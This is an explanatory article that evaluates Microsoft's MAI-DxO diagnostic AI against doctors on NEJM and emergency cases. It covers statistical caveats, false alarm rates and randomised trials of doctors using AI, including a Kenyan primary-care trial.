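If a case depends on recognizing a disease that hardly any generalist has seen, nearly all the doctors who attempt it will fail. After the first few failures, another one mostly confirms that the case is hard. Answers from the same doctor are also related, because a doctor with broad knowledge tends to do well on many cases.

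Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. When the answers fall into groups of equal size, the formula is:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the average number in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Treating each case as a group gives *n* = 764 and *m* = 13.6. The preprint does not report ρ, so the table shows a range of possible values.

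| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error around 19.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 764 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 337 | ±4.3 points |
| 0.3 | 159 | ±6.2 points |
| 0.6 | 89 | ±8.3 points |
| 1 | 56 | ±10.5 points |

In the last row, the doctors either all get a case right or all get it wrong, so their 764 answers contain no more information than 56. That is unrealistic, but even then the doctors' range would only reach about 30%, while the range for the system's 83.9% on the same cases starts at roughly 72%. The doctors' sample is therefore large enough to establish that the system did better on this test.

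The correction matters more for smaller differences, such as the effect of references. If the 22% and the 36% came from separate groups and each had a margin of error of 6.2 points, the margin around the 14-point difference would be √(6.2² + 6.2²), or about 9 points. References might then have closed anywhere from a tenth to almost two-fifths of the gap. It would be reasonable to say that they helped but did not close most of the gap, though "a quarter" would be a rough estimate.

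Carvalho and colleagues' objection is stronger as a point about who the doctors were. Statistics alone cannot establish that 21 people represent all generalists. Doctors who agree to spend hours on diagnostic puzzles may enjoy them and be better than average at solving them, or they may just have time to spare. The study also included only two countries. A larger group, recruited at random from a medical register, would give a better estimate of what a typical generalist can do, though it would have to score very differently to change the overall result.

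### Other doctors who attempted NEJM cases

Other studies suggest that the low scores were not unique to the doctors in Microsoft's study. In Google's study of AMIE, 20 clinicians read 302 of the journal's cases and listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Without assistance, they listed the correct disease in about a third of cases. With search engines and standard medical resources, they listed it in 44%. AMIE alone listed it in 59%.

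This task was easier than SDBench, but the clinicians still missed the right disease more than half the time, even with references. As in the *Science* paper, looking things up helped them, but not enough to catch up with the AI.

Buckley and colleagues likewise gave o3 the full account of each case. The model ranked the correct disease first in 60% of 377 cases and did better than a baseline of 20 physicians. The researchers also compared AI-written discussions of cases with those by the experts who had spoken at the conferences. Physicians who were not told the source of each discussion usually guessed it wrong, and tended to rate the AI's version higher. This is the closest thing to a comparison with specialists, but it measured the quality of the written reasoning, not whether the experts or the AI would more often reach the right diagnosis if they chose their own questions and tests.

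Another study, in *Science*, used an older reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. According to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), the model consistently outperformed physicians on a range of difficult reasoning tasks, including real emergency department cases. The summary still recommends treating such models as an aid to doctors until researchers have tested them on new patients during their care.

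Although these studies used different tasks and scoring rules, they all found that physicians working individually find these cases very hard and that recent language models do better under the same or similar rules. Microsoft's finding that its system did better than the doctors is therefore credible, but the size of the gap depends much more on how Microsoft set up the test.

### Generalist, specialist or hospital team?

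The main limit on the comparison is still the choice of generalists. 박 reports that TechCrunch noted that specialists or teams of doctors handle such difficult diagnoses in real hospitals. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the same warning directly after the figures. King and Nori described the doctors as experienced, which was true of their years in practice, but few generalists have much experience of the diseases in these cases.

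Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases range over the whole of medicine. This is more defensible than it may sound, because a specialist would have the same problem with most of the cases. Suppose a blood specialist could solve 60% of cases in that field but only 15% of the others, and that one case in ten concerned the blood. The specialist's overall score would be:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15% = 19.5%

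With these invented numbers, the specialist does no better than the generalists did. Specialists would have a real advantage only if each case went to someone in the right field. But telling a blood specialist that a case is in their field gives away part of the answer, because it rules out most other kinds of disease.

A more realistic test would include the referral. A generalist would take the first history and choose a specialist, who would then finish the investigation. They would solve a case only if the generalist picked the right field and the specialist found the disease. If the generalist were right 80% of the time and the specialist 70%, they would solve 56% of the cases. To match the system's 83.9%, each would have to be right about 92% of the time. A hospital can do better than this simple model suggests, because a specialist who finds nothing can send the patient to a colleague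 in another field.

The preprint discusses whether to compare AI with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Suitable comparison | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system help where there are no specialists? | A generalist with reference works | 36% for doctors, 83% for the system |
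| Could it replace a referral? | A generalist who can refer to specialists | Not tested |
| Is it better at diagnosis than a good hospital? | A full team working on new patients | Not tested |

For the first question, Microsoft's comparison is sensible. A doctor in a remote clinic may have nobody to consult, and Nori and colleagues say the system might be especially useful in such settings. Dominic King made a related argument to TechCrunch. According to Сизов, he called the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in health care. If the realistic alternative to the system is a generalist with a textbook or no doctor at all, the performance of a leading hospital's specialists is irrelevant.

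But a remote clinic also lacks many of the tests the system orders. In SDBench, a biopsy with special stains or a genetic test is available immediately. A doctor who cannot obtain them would get less from the system than its score suggests. A fair comparison for remote clinics would restrict both the system and the doctors to the tests these clinics can perform.

The third question is hard to answer with NEJM cases. The hospital's doctors made most of the published diagnoses, so a comparison with them would use their own conclusions as the answer key, and they would score close to 100%. The journal also seldom prints a case that nobody solved, so the comparison would leave out patients whose illness the hospital never identified.

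Researchers could give the cases to a team from another hospital, but its members might recognise a case from the journal. Using new patients would avoid this. The team and the AI system would each record a diagnosis before anyone knew the outcome, and independent physicians would later judge both diagnoses against everything learned since.

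## Does the result hold for ordinary patients?

MAI-DxO still beat doctors on the more typical emergency department cases in the *Science* paper, scoring 80% to their 47%. This lead of 33 percentage points was about half its 61-point lead on the NEJM cases. Neither score measures how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone with a minor illness or none.

Nori and colleagues write in the preprint that they did not know whether the system's gains on hard cases would carry over to everyday complaints. They also could not measure false alarms, because none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a benign condition. SDBench's original cases give a participant little reason to hold back from suspecting a rare disease, because the patient always has a disease, often a rare one.

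### Why rare diseases cause so many false alarms

The numbers in this example are invented. A disease affects 1 in 1,000 of the people who visit a clinic. A diagnostic system names the disease in 85% of those who have it, and wrongly names it in 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System names the disease | 85 | 1,998 | 2,083 |
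| System does not name it | 15 | 97,902 | 97,917 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 85 of the 2,083 patients the system flags, or about 4%, have the disease. The system correctly clears 98% of patients without the disease, but there are 999 such patients for every one who has it, so it still produces far more false alarms than correct diagnoses.

Statisticians call the 85% the system's sensitivity and the 98% its specificity. The 4% is the positive predictive value, the chance that a patient has the disease if the system says so. It depends on how common the disease is:

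positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false alarm rate (2% in the example) and *p* is the share of patients who have the disease. The same system gives very different results in different places:

| Share of patients with the disease | Chance that a flagged patient has it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
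| 1 in 2 | 98% |

A system can therefore score highly on patients selected because they were ill and still be wrong about most of the people it flags in a family doctor's surgery. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.085%, or about 1 in 1,200, for half the flagged patients in the first row to have the disease. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a study would need about 3,500 patients without the disease, and no false alarms among them, to show a rate that low.

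MAI-DxO gives each patient one diagnosis out of thousands rather than detecting a single disease, and its real false alarm rate could be well above or below 2%. The example shows only that this rate matters a great deal and that we can learn nothing about it from accuracy on the NEJM cases.

A good diagnostician also adjusts to the setting, because the same finding can justify different conclusions in a clinic and in a journal case. Suppose a finding is 20 times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one. In a clinic that sees 1,000 patients with the common disease for each one with the rare disease, a patient with the finding is still 50 times as likely to have the common disease. Among journal cases, where the two diseases might appear equally often, a patient with the finding is 20 times as likely to have the rare one.

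This may have affected both sides of Microsoft's comparison. The doctors came from practices where common explanations are usually right, which put them at a disadvantage on the NEJM cases. Microsoft's team refined MAI-DxO's instructions on 248 of those cases, so the instructions may have come to favour unusual diseases. If so, some of what helped the system on the benchmark would make it worse at diagnosing patients in a clinic.

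### What a false alarm costs the patient

A doctor who takes the system's diagnosis seriously will try to confirm it. If all 2,083 flagged patients in the example had a biopsy, and 1% of biopsies caused a serious complication, about 21 people would be injured, including about 20 who didn't have the disease. At $2,000 each, the biopsies would cost about $49,000 for every case of the disease they confirmed. SDBench's cost estimate would include the price of the biopsies but not the injuries.

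More testing also produces more false alarms. Laboratories commonly set the normal range of a blood test to cover 95% of healthy people, so 5% of them get an abnormal result. If a healthy person has seven independent tests, about as many as the doctors in the preprint ordered per case, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. With 20 tests, it is 64%. An abnormal result may lead to a scan, and the scan may show a harmless lump that doctors then feel they have to remove.

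SDBench's prices also leave out delay, which matters in an acute illness, and the question of whether an insurer will authorise a test.

Adding healthy patients to SDBench would not be enough to measure false alarms, because the results the Gatekeeper invents may be misleading less often than real ones. If it always invented normal results for healthy people, the misleading results that cause false alarms in real life would hardly ever appear. Researchers would have to make the Gatekeeper return wrong results as often as real tests do, or use only results that a hospital recorded.

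### The emergency cases in the *Science* paper

Microsoft offers the 325 emergency cases in response to the complaint that the NEJM cases are too unusual. The Express Tribune describes their source as "a major database of emergency room admissions". This is almost certainly MIMIC, which the SDBench project page lists alongside the NEJM cases. Its records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston.

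EconoTimes calls the cases "more typical", but cases can be more typical than the NEJM series and still be unusual. Neither EconoTimes nor The Express Tribune explains how Microsoft selected the cases, what it treated as the correct diagnosis, or whether any of the patients had nothing seriously wrong. How well the 80% figure applies to ordinary patients depends on these details. For example, if "admissions" means people who stayed in hospital, doctors had already sent home the patients most likely to be wrongly diagnosed with a serious illness.

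The change in scores from one set to the other is informative:

| | NEJM cases | Emergency cases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% | −3 points |
| Doctors | 22% (36% with reference works) | 47% | +25 points (+11) |

The doctors did much better on the emergency cases, as we would expect if these were closer to their daily work. The system did not improve. With 325 cases, the margin of error around 80% is about four percentage points, so its accuracy may not have changed. But we might have expected a system that can solve four out of five of the journal's puzzles to do better on more familiar diseases.

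One possible reason is that the answer key may be less reliable for ordinary patients. The journal's diagnoses come from a hospital's full investigation and an expert discussion, while a routine record may list a diagnosis that somebody entered in a hurry. If 10% of the recorded diagnoses were wrong, a participant who diagnosed every patient correctly would score only about 90%. Such errors also limit the doctors' score, but they have the most effect on whoever scores closest to that limit.

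Another possible reason is that routine records contain less information. A conference case runs to several pages and normally includes the finding that settled the diagnosis. An emergency record may contain only a short history and a few test results, so the Gatekeeper probably has to invent more of its replies. Physicians checked the Gatekeeper for the preprint before these cases were part of the benchmark.

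As with the NEJM cases, the doctors' score does not measure how often they diagnose real patients correctly. They still solved only 47% of the cases when the diseases were more typical, which suggests that something other than rare diseases makes SDBench hard for them.

### The Beth Israel Deaconess study

A separate *Science* study, which compared OpenAI's older o1 model with physicians, used real emergency records instead of a simulated patient. Brodeur and colleagues, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, published it on 30 April 2026. They gave o1 the records of 76 patients from the hospital's emergency department.

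The researchers asked for a diagnosis at three stages of each patient's visit. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the stages ran from triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency, to hospital admission. Two physicians worked from the same records. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the model. This matters because graders have to judge whether an answer is close enough to the correct diagnosis.

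The table shows the results at triage. The numbers of patients follow from the percentages.

| Who made the diagnosis | Exact or very close | Patients, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67% | 51 |
| First physician | 55% | 42 |
| Second physician | 50% | 38 |

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports only the first physician's 55%. Human Progress, reprinting part of a *Science* news report, gives a range of roughly 50% to 55%, which is fairer because it shows that the two physicians also differed from each other.

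With 76 patients, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 11 points. The model got nine more patients right than the first physician, which could be due to chance, and 13 more than the second, which is harder to attribute to chance. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession, and a different pair might have scored higher than the model or much lower.

The model's lead was 12 to 17 points, smaller than the 33 points in Microsoft's emergency set. The two studies used different models, patients and scoring rules, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from using real records. Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1 whatever the hospital had recorded by each stage, instead of letting it choose questions and tests. This avoided the problem of invented findings, but it left untested the skill that SDBench was designed to measure.

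TechSpot describes a patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, who improved with treatment and then got worse. The doctors suspected that the medication was failing. The model pointed instead to the patient's lupus, an immune disease that can cause inflammation in many parts of the body, and Michigan Public reports that its assessment was correct. The model worked from the same electronic records as the doctors, so a second opinion of this kind needs no new test.

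epocrates likewise sees the most promise for second opinions early in a patient's care, when there is little information. Doctors at that stage have to choose the first tests and treatments, so a better list of possibilities could change what happens next.

The experiment on emergency records was one of six in the study, which involved more than 100 physicians. The others used written cases, including NEJM conference cases and cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching platform whose cases Nori and colleagues consider less difficult. On questions about diagnostic reasoning, o1 scored 97% and the physicians 74%. On questions about management, or what to do for the patient next, o1 scored 89% and the physicians 34%.

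The study has several limits besides its size. The model received only text, so it did not interpret scans or heart tracings. It worked alone, so the results do not show what happens when a doctor uses it. The cases came only from internal and emergency medicine. Because the last stage was admission to the hospital, the patients were probably sicker than the many emergency visitors who go home the same day. Like the NEJM cases, these cases provide little evidence about false alarms in people with minor complaints.

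The evidence also comes from only a few places. Microsoft's emergency cases and the 76 patients appear to come from the same Boston teaching hospital, and the NEJM conferences take place at another. A fever has different likely causes in Boston, Lagos and rural India, and hospitals differ in which tests they order and how much their staff write down. Adding records from other countries would improve the benchmark more than adding more from Boston.

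### When the likeliest diagnosis is the wrong one to act on

Both emergency tests score participants on naming the disease, but emergency doctors often have a more urgent task, which is to rule out conditions that could kill a patient within hours. Semafor gives the example of a fever that could be seasonal flu or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Decision theory shows why the likeliest diagnosis may not be the right one to act on. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has sepsis, *H* the harm of treating one who does not, and *p* the probability of sepsis. Treatment is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means:

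*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the benefit is 49 times the harm, the threshold for treating is 1/50, or 2%. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 5% chance of sepsis and a 95% chance of flu should therefore treat for sepsis, even though flu is much more likely.

Under SDBench's accuracy score, the answer "flu" would be correct for 95 out of 100 such patients, and a cautious doctor who answered "sepsis" would be wrong for the same 95. A missed case of sepsis also counts as one error, the same as a missed case of flu. Two systems could both score 80% on the emergency cases while one made all its mistakes on mild illnesses and the other sent patients with sepsis home. The researchers would need to report errors on dangerous diseases separately to show the difference.

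Brodeur and colleagues' management questions come closer to testing this kind of decision. The model's lead was much larger on these questions than on diagnosis, but the cases were written and the answers didn't affect any patient's care.

### Weaker results on hospital records

Other studies of real records suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the disease. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested an AI system called MIRA on 574 cases from MIMIC. It compared MIRA's answers with the diagnosis codes that the hospital recorded at discharge. MIRA averaged 88.9% across eight diseases:

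| Disease | MIRA's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 98.6% |
| Pancreatitis | 92.3% |
| Urinary tract infection | 77.6% |
| Pneumonia | 72.4% |

MIRA's average is higher than MAI-DxO's 80% on emergency cases, but its task was much narrower because all its patients had one of eight conditions. Of the 574 cases, 148 were appendicitis, the easiest of the eight to diagnose. The same system would have a lower overall accuracy at a hospital with more pneumonia and less appendicitis.

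The lowest of these scores are for two everyday infections. One likely explanation is that appendicitis usually leaves clear evidence on a scan or in the operating theatre, while pneumonia is more often a judgement based on several uncertain signs, so its discharge code may record one doctor's opinion rather than an established fact. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that some context from a patient's arrival may never enter the record, so a single code can misrepresent how well a system did. Its researchers also had two groups of physicians each work through 311 of the cases, to compare MIRA with people as well as with codes.

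More information does not always help either. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 study from a single hospital, tested four language models on patients in emergency intensive care. Each model received data from a patient's first 24 hours, then the complete record. The table shows how often each model's first-choice diagnosis was correct.

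| Model | First 24 hours | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Qiyuan 3.0.1, built for critical care | 68.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.2% | 51.6% |

None of the declines was statistically significant, so the study does not show that extra data made the models worse, but it also gives no sign that the data helped. On the NEJM cases, by contrast, o3 became more accurate as Buckley and colleagues gave it more of each case.

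The contrast may come from how the two kinds of text are produced. The journal's editors include a finding because it matters to the story. An intensive care record collects readings and notes throughout the patient's stay, and most of them have nothing to do with the diagnosis. In SDBench the participant asks for each finding separately and gets a short, relevant answer, so MAI-DxO has not had to search a long record for the few facts that matter to the diagnosis.

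*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a study from several hospitals published in November 2026, found that the two best models it tested diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly, or 64%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The two models, DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI reasoning model accessed through Microsoft's Copilot, are well behind current models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how newer models would do, but it is a reason to test them on the same kind of case.

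Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a September 2026 benchmark on which medical AI did very well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on real patient cases. This supports Microsoft's decision to stop using exam questions. It is less clear whether the result counts against MAI-DxO, which never had a list of answers to choose from.

None of these studies tested MAI-DxO, and several used a plain model with no panel. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that 80% on one emergency set will hold in another hospital with other diseases and different record-keeping. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* also consider current benchmarks inadequate for evaluating medical superintelligence. They want standardised tests, based on clinical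 tasks, before hospitals deploy such systems.

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, includes a useful stress test that removes information on purpose and examines whether users could still trust the system's decisions. With ordinary patients, information is often limited, and the safest answer may be that nobody can tell yet. SDBench can't reward that answer because every case has to end in a diagnosis.

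### What a written record leaves out

All these tests, including SDBench, replace the patient with text. Information gets lost at each step from patient to text. The patient notices only some symptoms and mentions only some of those. A nurse or doctor then writes down what seems relevant, usually in a hurry.

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department and says he has indigestion. The triage note reads "upper abdominal pain, 4 out of 10". A doctor walking past sees he is grey and sweating, and orders a heart tracing at once, because a heart attack can feel like indigestion. If nobody writes down how he looked, an AI system reading the note has no reason to treat him differently from a patient with an upset stomach.

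A physical examination loses even more when it is written down. "Abdomen tender" may summarize several minutes in which a doctor pressed on different places, watched the patient's face and noticed when the muscles tightened. Unlike someone reading the note, the doctor can press again if a later result is surprising.

Patients also leave things out. They may be embarrassed about how much they drink, afraid of a violent partner sitting next to them, or unaware that a herbal remedy counts as medicine. Experienced doctors notice hesitation and ask again later, or find a reason to speak to the patient alone. SDBench does not test this skill.

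A record can also make diagnosis easier than it was at the time. If a doctor ordered a blood test for heart damage, the order shows that someone suspected a heart attack. By the time of admission, the notes may state the working diagnosis. A model that reads the record benefits from the thinking of the doctors who examined the patient, so its score partly reflects their skill.

Physicians who work from the same text as the AI system probably score lower than they would if they could examine the patients. Researchers could measure the difference by having one doctor examine each patient and another read only the notes, then comparing their scores.

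## Do doctors and patients do better when they use such AI?

Doctors working on written cases usually do somewhat better with a language model than without one, but rarely better than the model alone. In a trial of 9,691 patients in Kenyan clinics, AI assistance did not significantly reduce the number whose treatment failed. Members of the public who asked chatbots about symptoms did far worse than the same chatbots alone.

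None of these studies used MAI-DxO. In October 2026, Microsoft announced plans to test it with hospital patients but gave no start date.

### Why a high score may not help the user

SDBench scores the diagnosis that MAI-DxO gives. In a hospital, a doctor would read that diagnosis and decide what to do, and might reject a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one. The system may also miss a disease if nobody tells it about the decisive symptom.

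Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 50. These numbers are invented, as is the overlap between them:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 45 | 35 |
| AI wrong | 5 | 15 |

The AI's advice can help in the 35 cases that only the AI gets right, and it can do harm in the five that only the doctor gets right. If the other cases stay as they are, the number of correct diagnoses with AI advice is:

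45 + *r* × 35 + (1 − *s*) × 5

Here *r* is the share of the 35 correct suggestions that the doctor accepts, and *s* is the share of the five wrong ones.

| How the doctor responds | *r* | *s* | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Accepts 40% of suggestions, right or wrong | 40% | 40% | 62 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Usually tells right from wrong | 90% | 20% | 80.5 |
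| Always tells right from wrong | 100% | 0% | 85 |

A doctor who usually recognises good advice does only slightly better than one who always follows the AI. Even a doctor who never accepts a wrong suggestion has to accept six out of seven correct ones to match the AI. The more accurate the AI is compared with the doctor, the fewer of its mistakes the doctor can correct, and the more accuracy the doctor loses by overruling it.

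### Fifty doctors with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial of this kind, run at the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). They randomly chose half of the doctors to use ChatGPT Plus, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. All the doctors could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Because the doctors were assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups would probably be due to the AI.

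Doctors earned points for listing plausible diseases, for giving evidence for and against each one, for the final diagnosis and for proposing sensible next steps. The percentages below are therefore marks for reasoning, not shares of correct diagnoses, so we can't compare them with scores on SDBench.

| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% |
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% |
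| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two-point difference between the groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 8 points, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. But even eight points would be only half the lead that GPT-4 alone had over the doctors without it, which was 16 points after statistical adjustment. That lead is also imprecise (2 to 30 points), because GPT-4 answered just six cases, three times each.

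All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had consulted the chatbot. But 14 of the 50 participants had used ChatGPT at most once before the trial. The doctors also wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had carefully refined the one they used to test GPT-4 alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists three possible reasons why the doctors gained so little, but notes that the trial tested none of them: poor prompting, attachment to their first ideas, and rejection of correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. Training could improve prompting, but a doctor who distrusts a correct answer will probably still distrust it when it comes from a better prompt.

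### What happened when AI was part of the work

In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) changed how doctors used the model. They recruited 70 American doctors and used the same cases and scoring method as Goh and colleagues. Eric Horvitz, a co-author of the MAI-DxO preprint, worked on both trials.

The researchers gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse the case, compare its conclusions with the doctor's, and note where they agreed and disagreed. They also showed participants how to paste in the whole case. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered alone, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

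| How the doctors worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75% |
| AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using AI led to significantly higher scores. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but the results section gives 87%. Neither differs significantly from the scores of doctors with AI.) Doctors without AI scored about the same as in the earlier trial, so the larger gain probably came from how doctors with AI used the model, though doctors had also had another year to get used to chatbots.

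The score without AI comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so some of that group's seven-point gain may be due to looking at the case twice. This does not apply to the first-opinion group's gain of about ten points, because that group consisted of different doctors.

The second-opinion group's marks for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases after the doctors consulted the AI and down in 12. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored almost nine points higher still on these two parts.

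The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The AI was supposed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues found signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answers had influenced the AI's analysis. A hospital could avoid this by sending the AI the case alone and adding the doctor's opinion later. Otherwise, the AI may repeat a doctor's mistake and make it look independently confirmed.

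Google's study of AMIE on NEJM cases, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), also tested doctors who used the model. Clinicians first listed possible diseases without help, then revised their lists with search engines and standard medical resources. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians could also use the model for the revision.

| Who made the list | Correct disease on the list |
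|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 36% |
| Clinicians with search | 44% |
| Clinicians with search and the model | 52% |
| The model alone | 59% |

Adding the model helped clinicians about as much as adding search had, and those who used it still missed diseases that the model listed when working alone. The cases were the same kind as SDBench's, so this is the closest available evidence on what a doctor might gain from MAI-DxO. But the clinicians never had to decide whether to follow a computer's suggestion to order a biopsy.

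AI may also help doctors decide on treatment. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to care for the patients in five written cases. Half of the doctors used GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises several of these trials, they scored higher than the other doctors but took longer, and again did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a review by Wang and colleagues that found an average benefit for diagnosis across many studies. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the review warned of publication bias, the tendency for studies with favourable results to be published more often.

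### When the advice is wrong

People tend to rely on a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. This matters for MAI-DxO because a system that solves 83% of cases still misdiagnoses about one in six.

Jabbour and colleagues measured how AI predictions affected clinicians' diagnoses in a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians, published in 2023. The participants read cases about patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased.

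Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, while a biased model's predictions lowered it by about 11. *AI Consilium* notes that showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each prediction did not prevent this drop.

MAI-DxO explains its diagnoses through a long written debate among imaginary doctors. This explanation is useful only if the reader can tell good reasoning from bad. A generalist who has never seen a case of Erdheim-Chester disease may find incorrect reasoning about it as convincing as correct reasoning.

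In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged answers from two kinds of AI. With a model that reasoned without tools, they trusted a wrong answer 67 times and distrusted a correct one 37 times. They made significantly fewer of these mistakes with an "agentic" version, which used tools whose results they could check. This is promising, but the study measured what physicians said they would rely on, not what they did for patients.

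Telling doctors to be more sceptical would therefore reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, so they need some indication of which answers are doubtful. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also reports both a benefit and a harm from the technology.

### The trial in Kenyan clinics

All of these trials used written cases, so none could show whether patients got better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured this at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a Kenyan company whose patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine.

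The AI, AI Consult, was part of the clinics' electronic records system and ran on GPT-4o. As the clinical officer typed, the model checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The officer got this advice without asking and was free to ignore it.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the AI with one patient could have used it with the next. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part.

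Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm, such as from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Kenyan family physicians decided which events were failures, without knowing whether the clinical officer had used AI.

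| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This difference was not statistically significant, because the confidence interval includes 1.

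The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. If patients at that clinic were more likely to return with unresolved symptoms, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, though each was very uncertain.

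The effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. This was ambitious, because many failures have nothing to do with the diagnosis. A patient may get the right drug and not take it, or have an infection that takes three weeks to clear.

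How many patients would a trial need to detect a more realistic effect? For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the approximate number per group is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If wrong diagnoses cause a quarter of treatment failures and the AI prevents half of those, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.75%. Detecting that drop would take about 46,000 patients per group, according to the formula. Patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar results, so the researchers multiplied the number of patients by 1.5 in their plan. That makes about 69,000 per group, or 138,000 in total, 14 times as many as took part. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

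### Better notes, similar outcomes

The AI had a clearer effect on what the clinical officers wrote. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher.

This may mean the officers made better decisions, but they could also copy the AI's suggestions into their notes. A reviewer who reads only the notes can't tell whether the officer had thought of the diagnosis or whether the treatment changed along with the text. Prescribing of malaria drugs, prescribing of antibiotics for fever, and diagnosis of high blood pressure did not differ significantly.

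An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had a similar pattern. It covered about 40,000 visits, and reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Penda had tried an earlier language model assistant and decision trees, which could not handle the variety of patients. It designed the version of AI Consult in the study to interrupt only at important moments, because clinicians who get too many alerts stop reading them.

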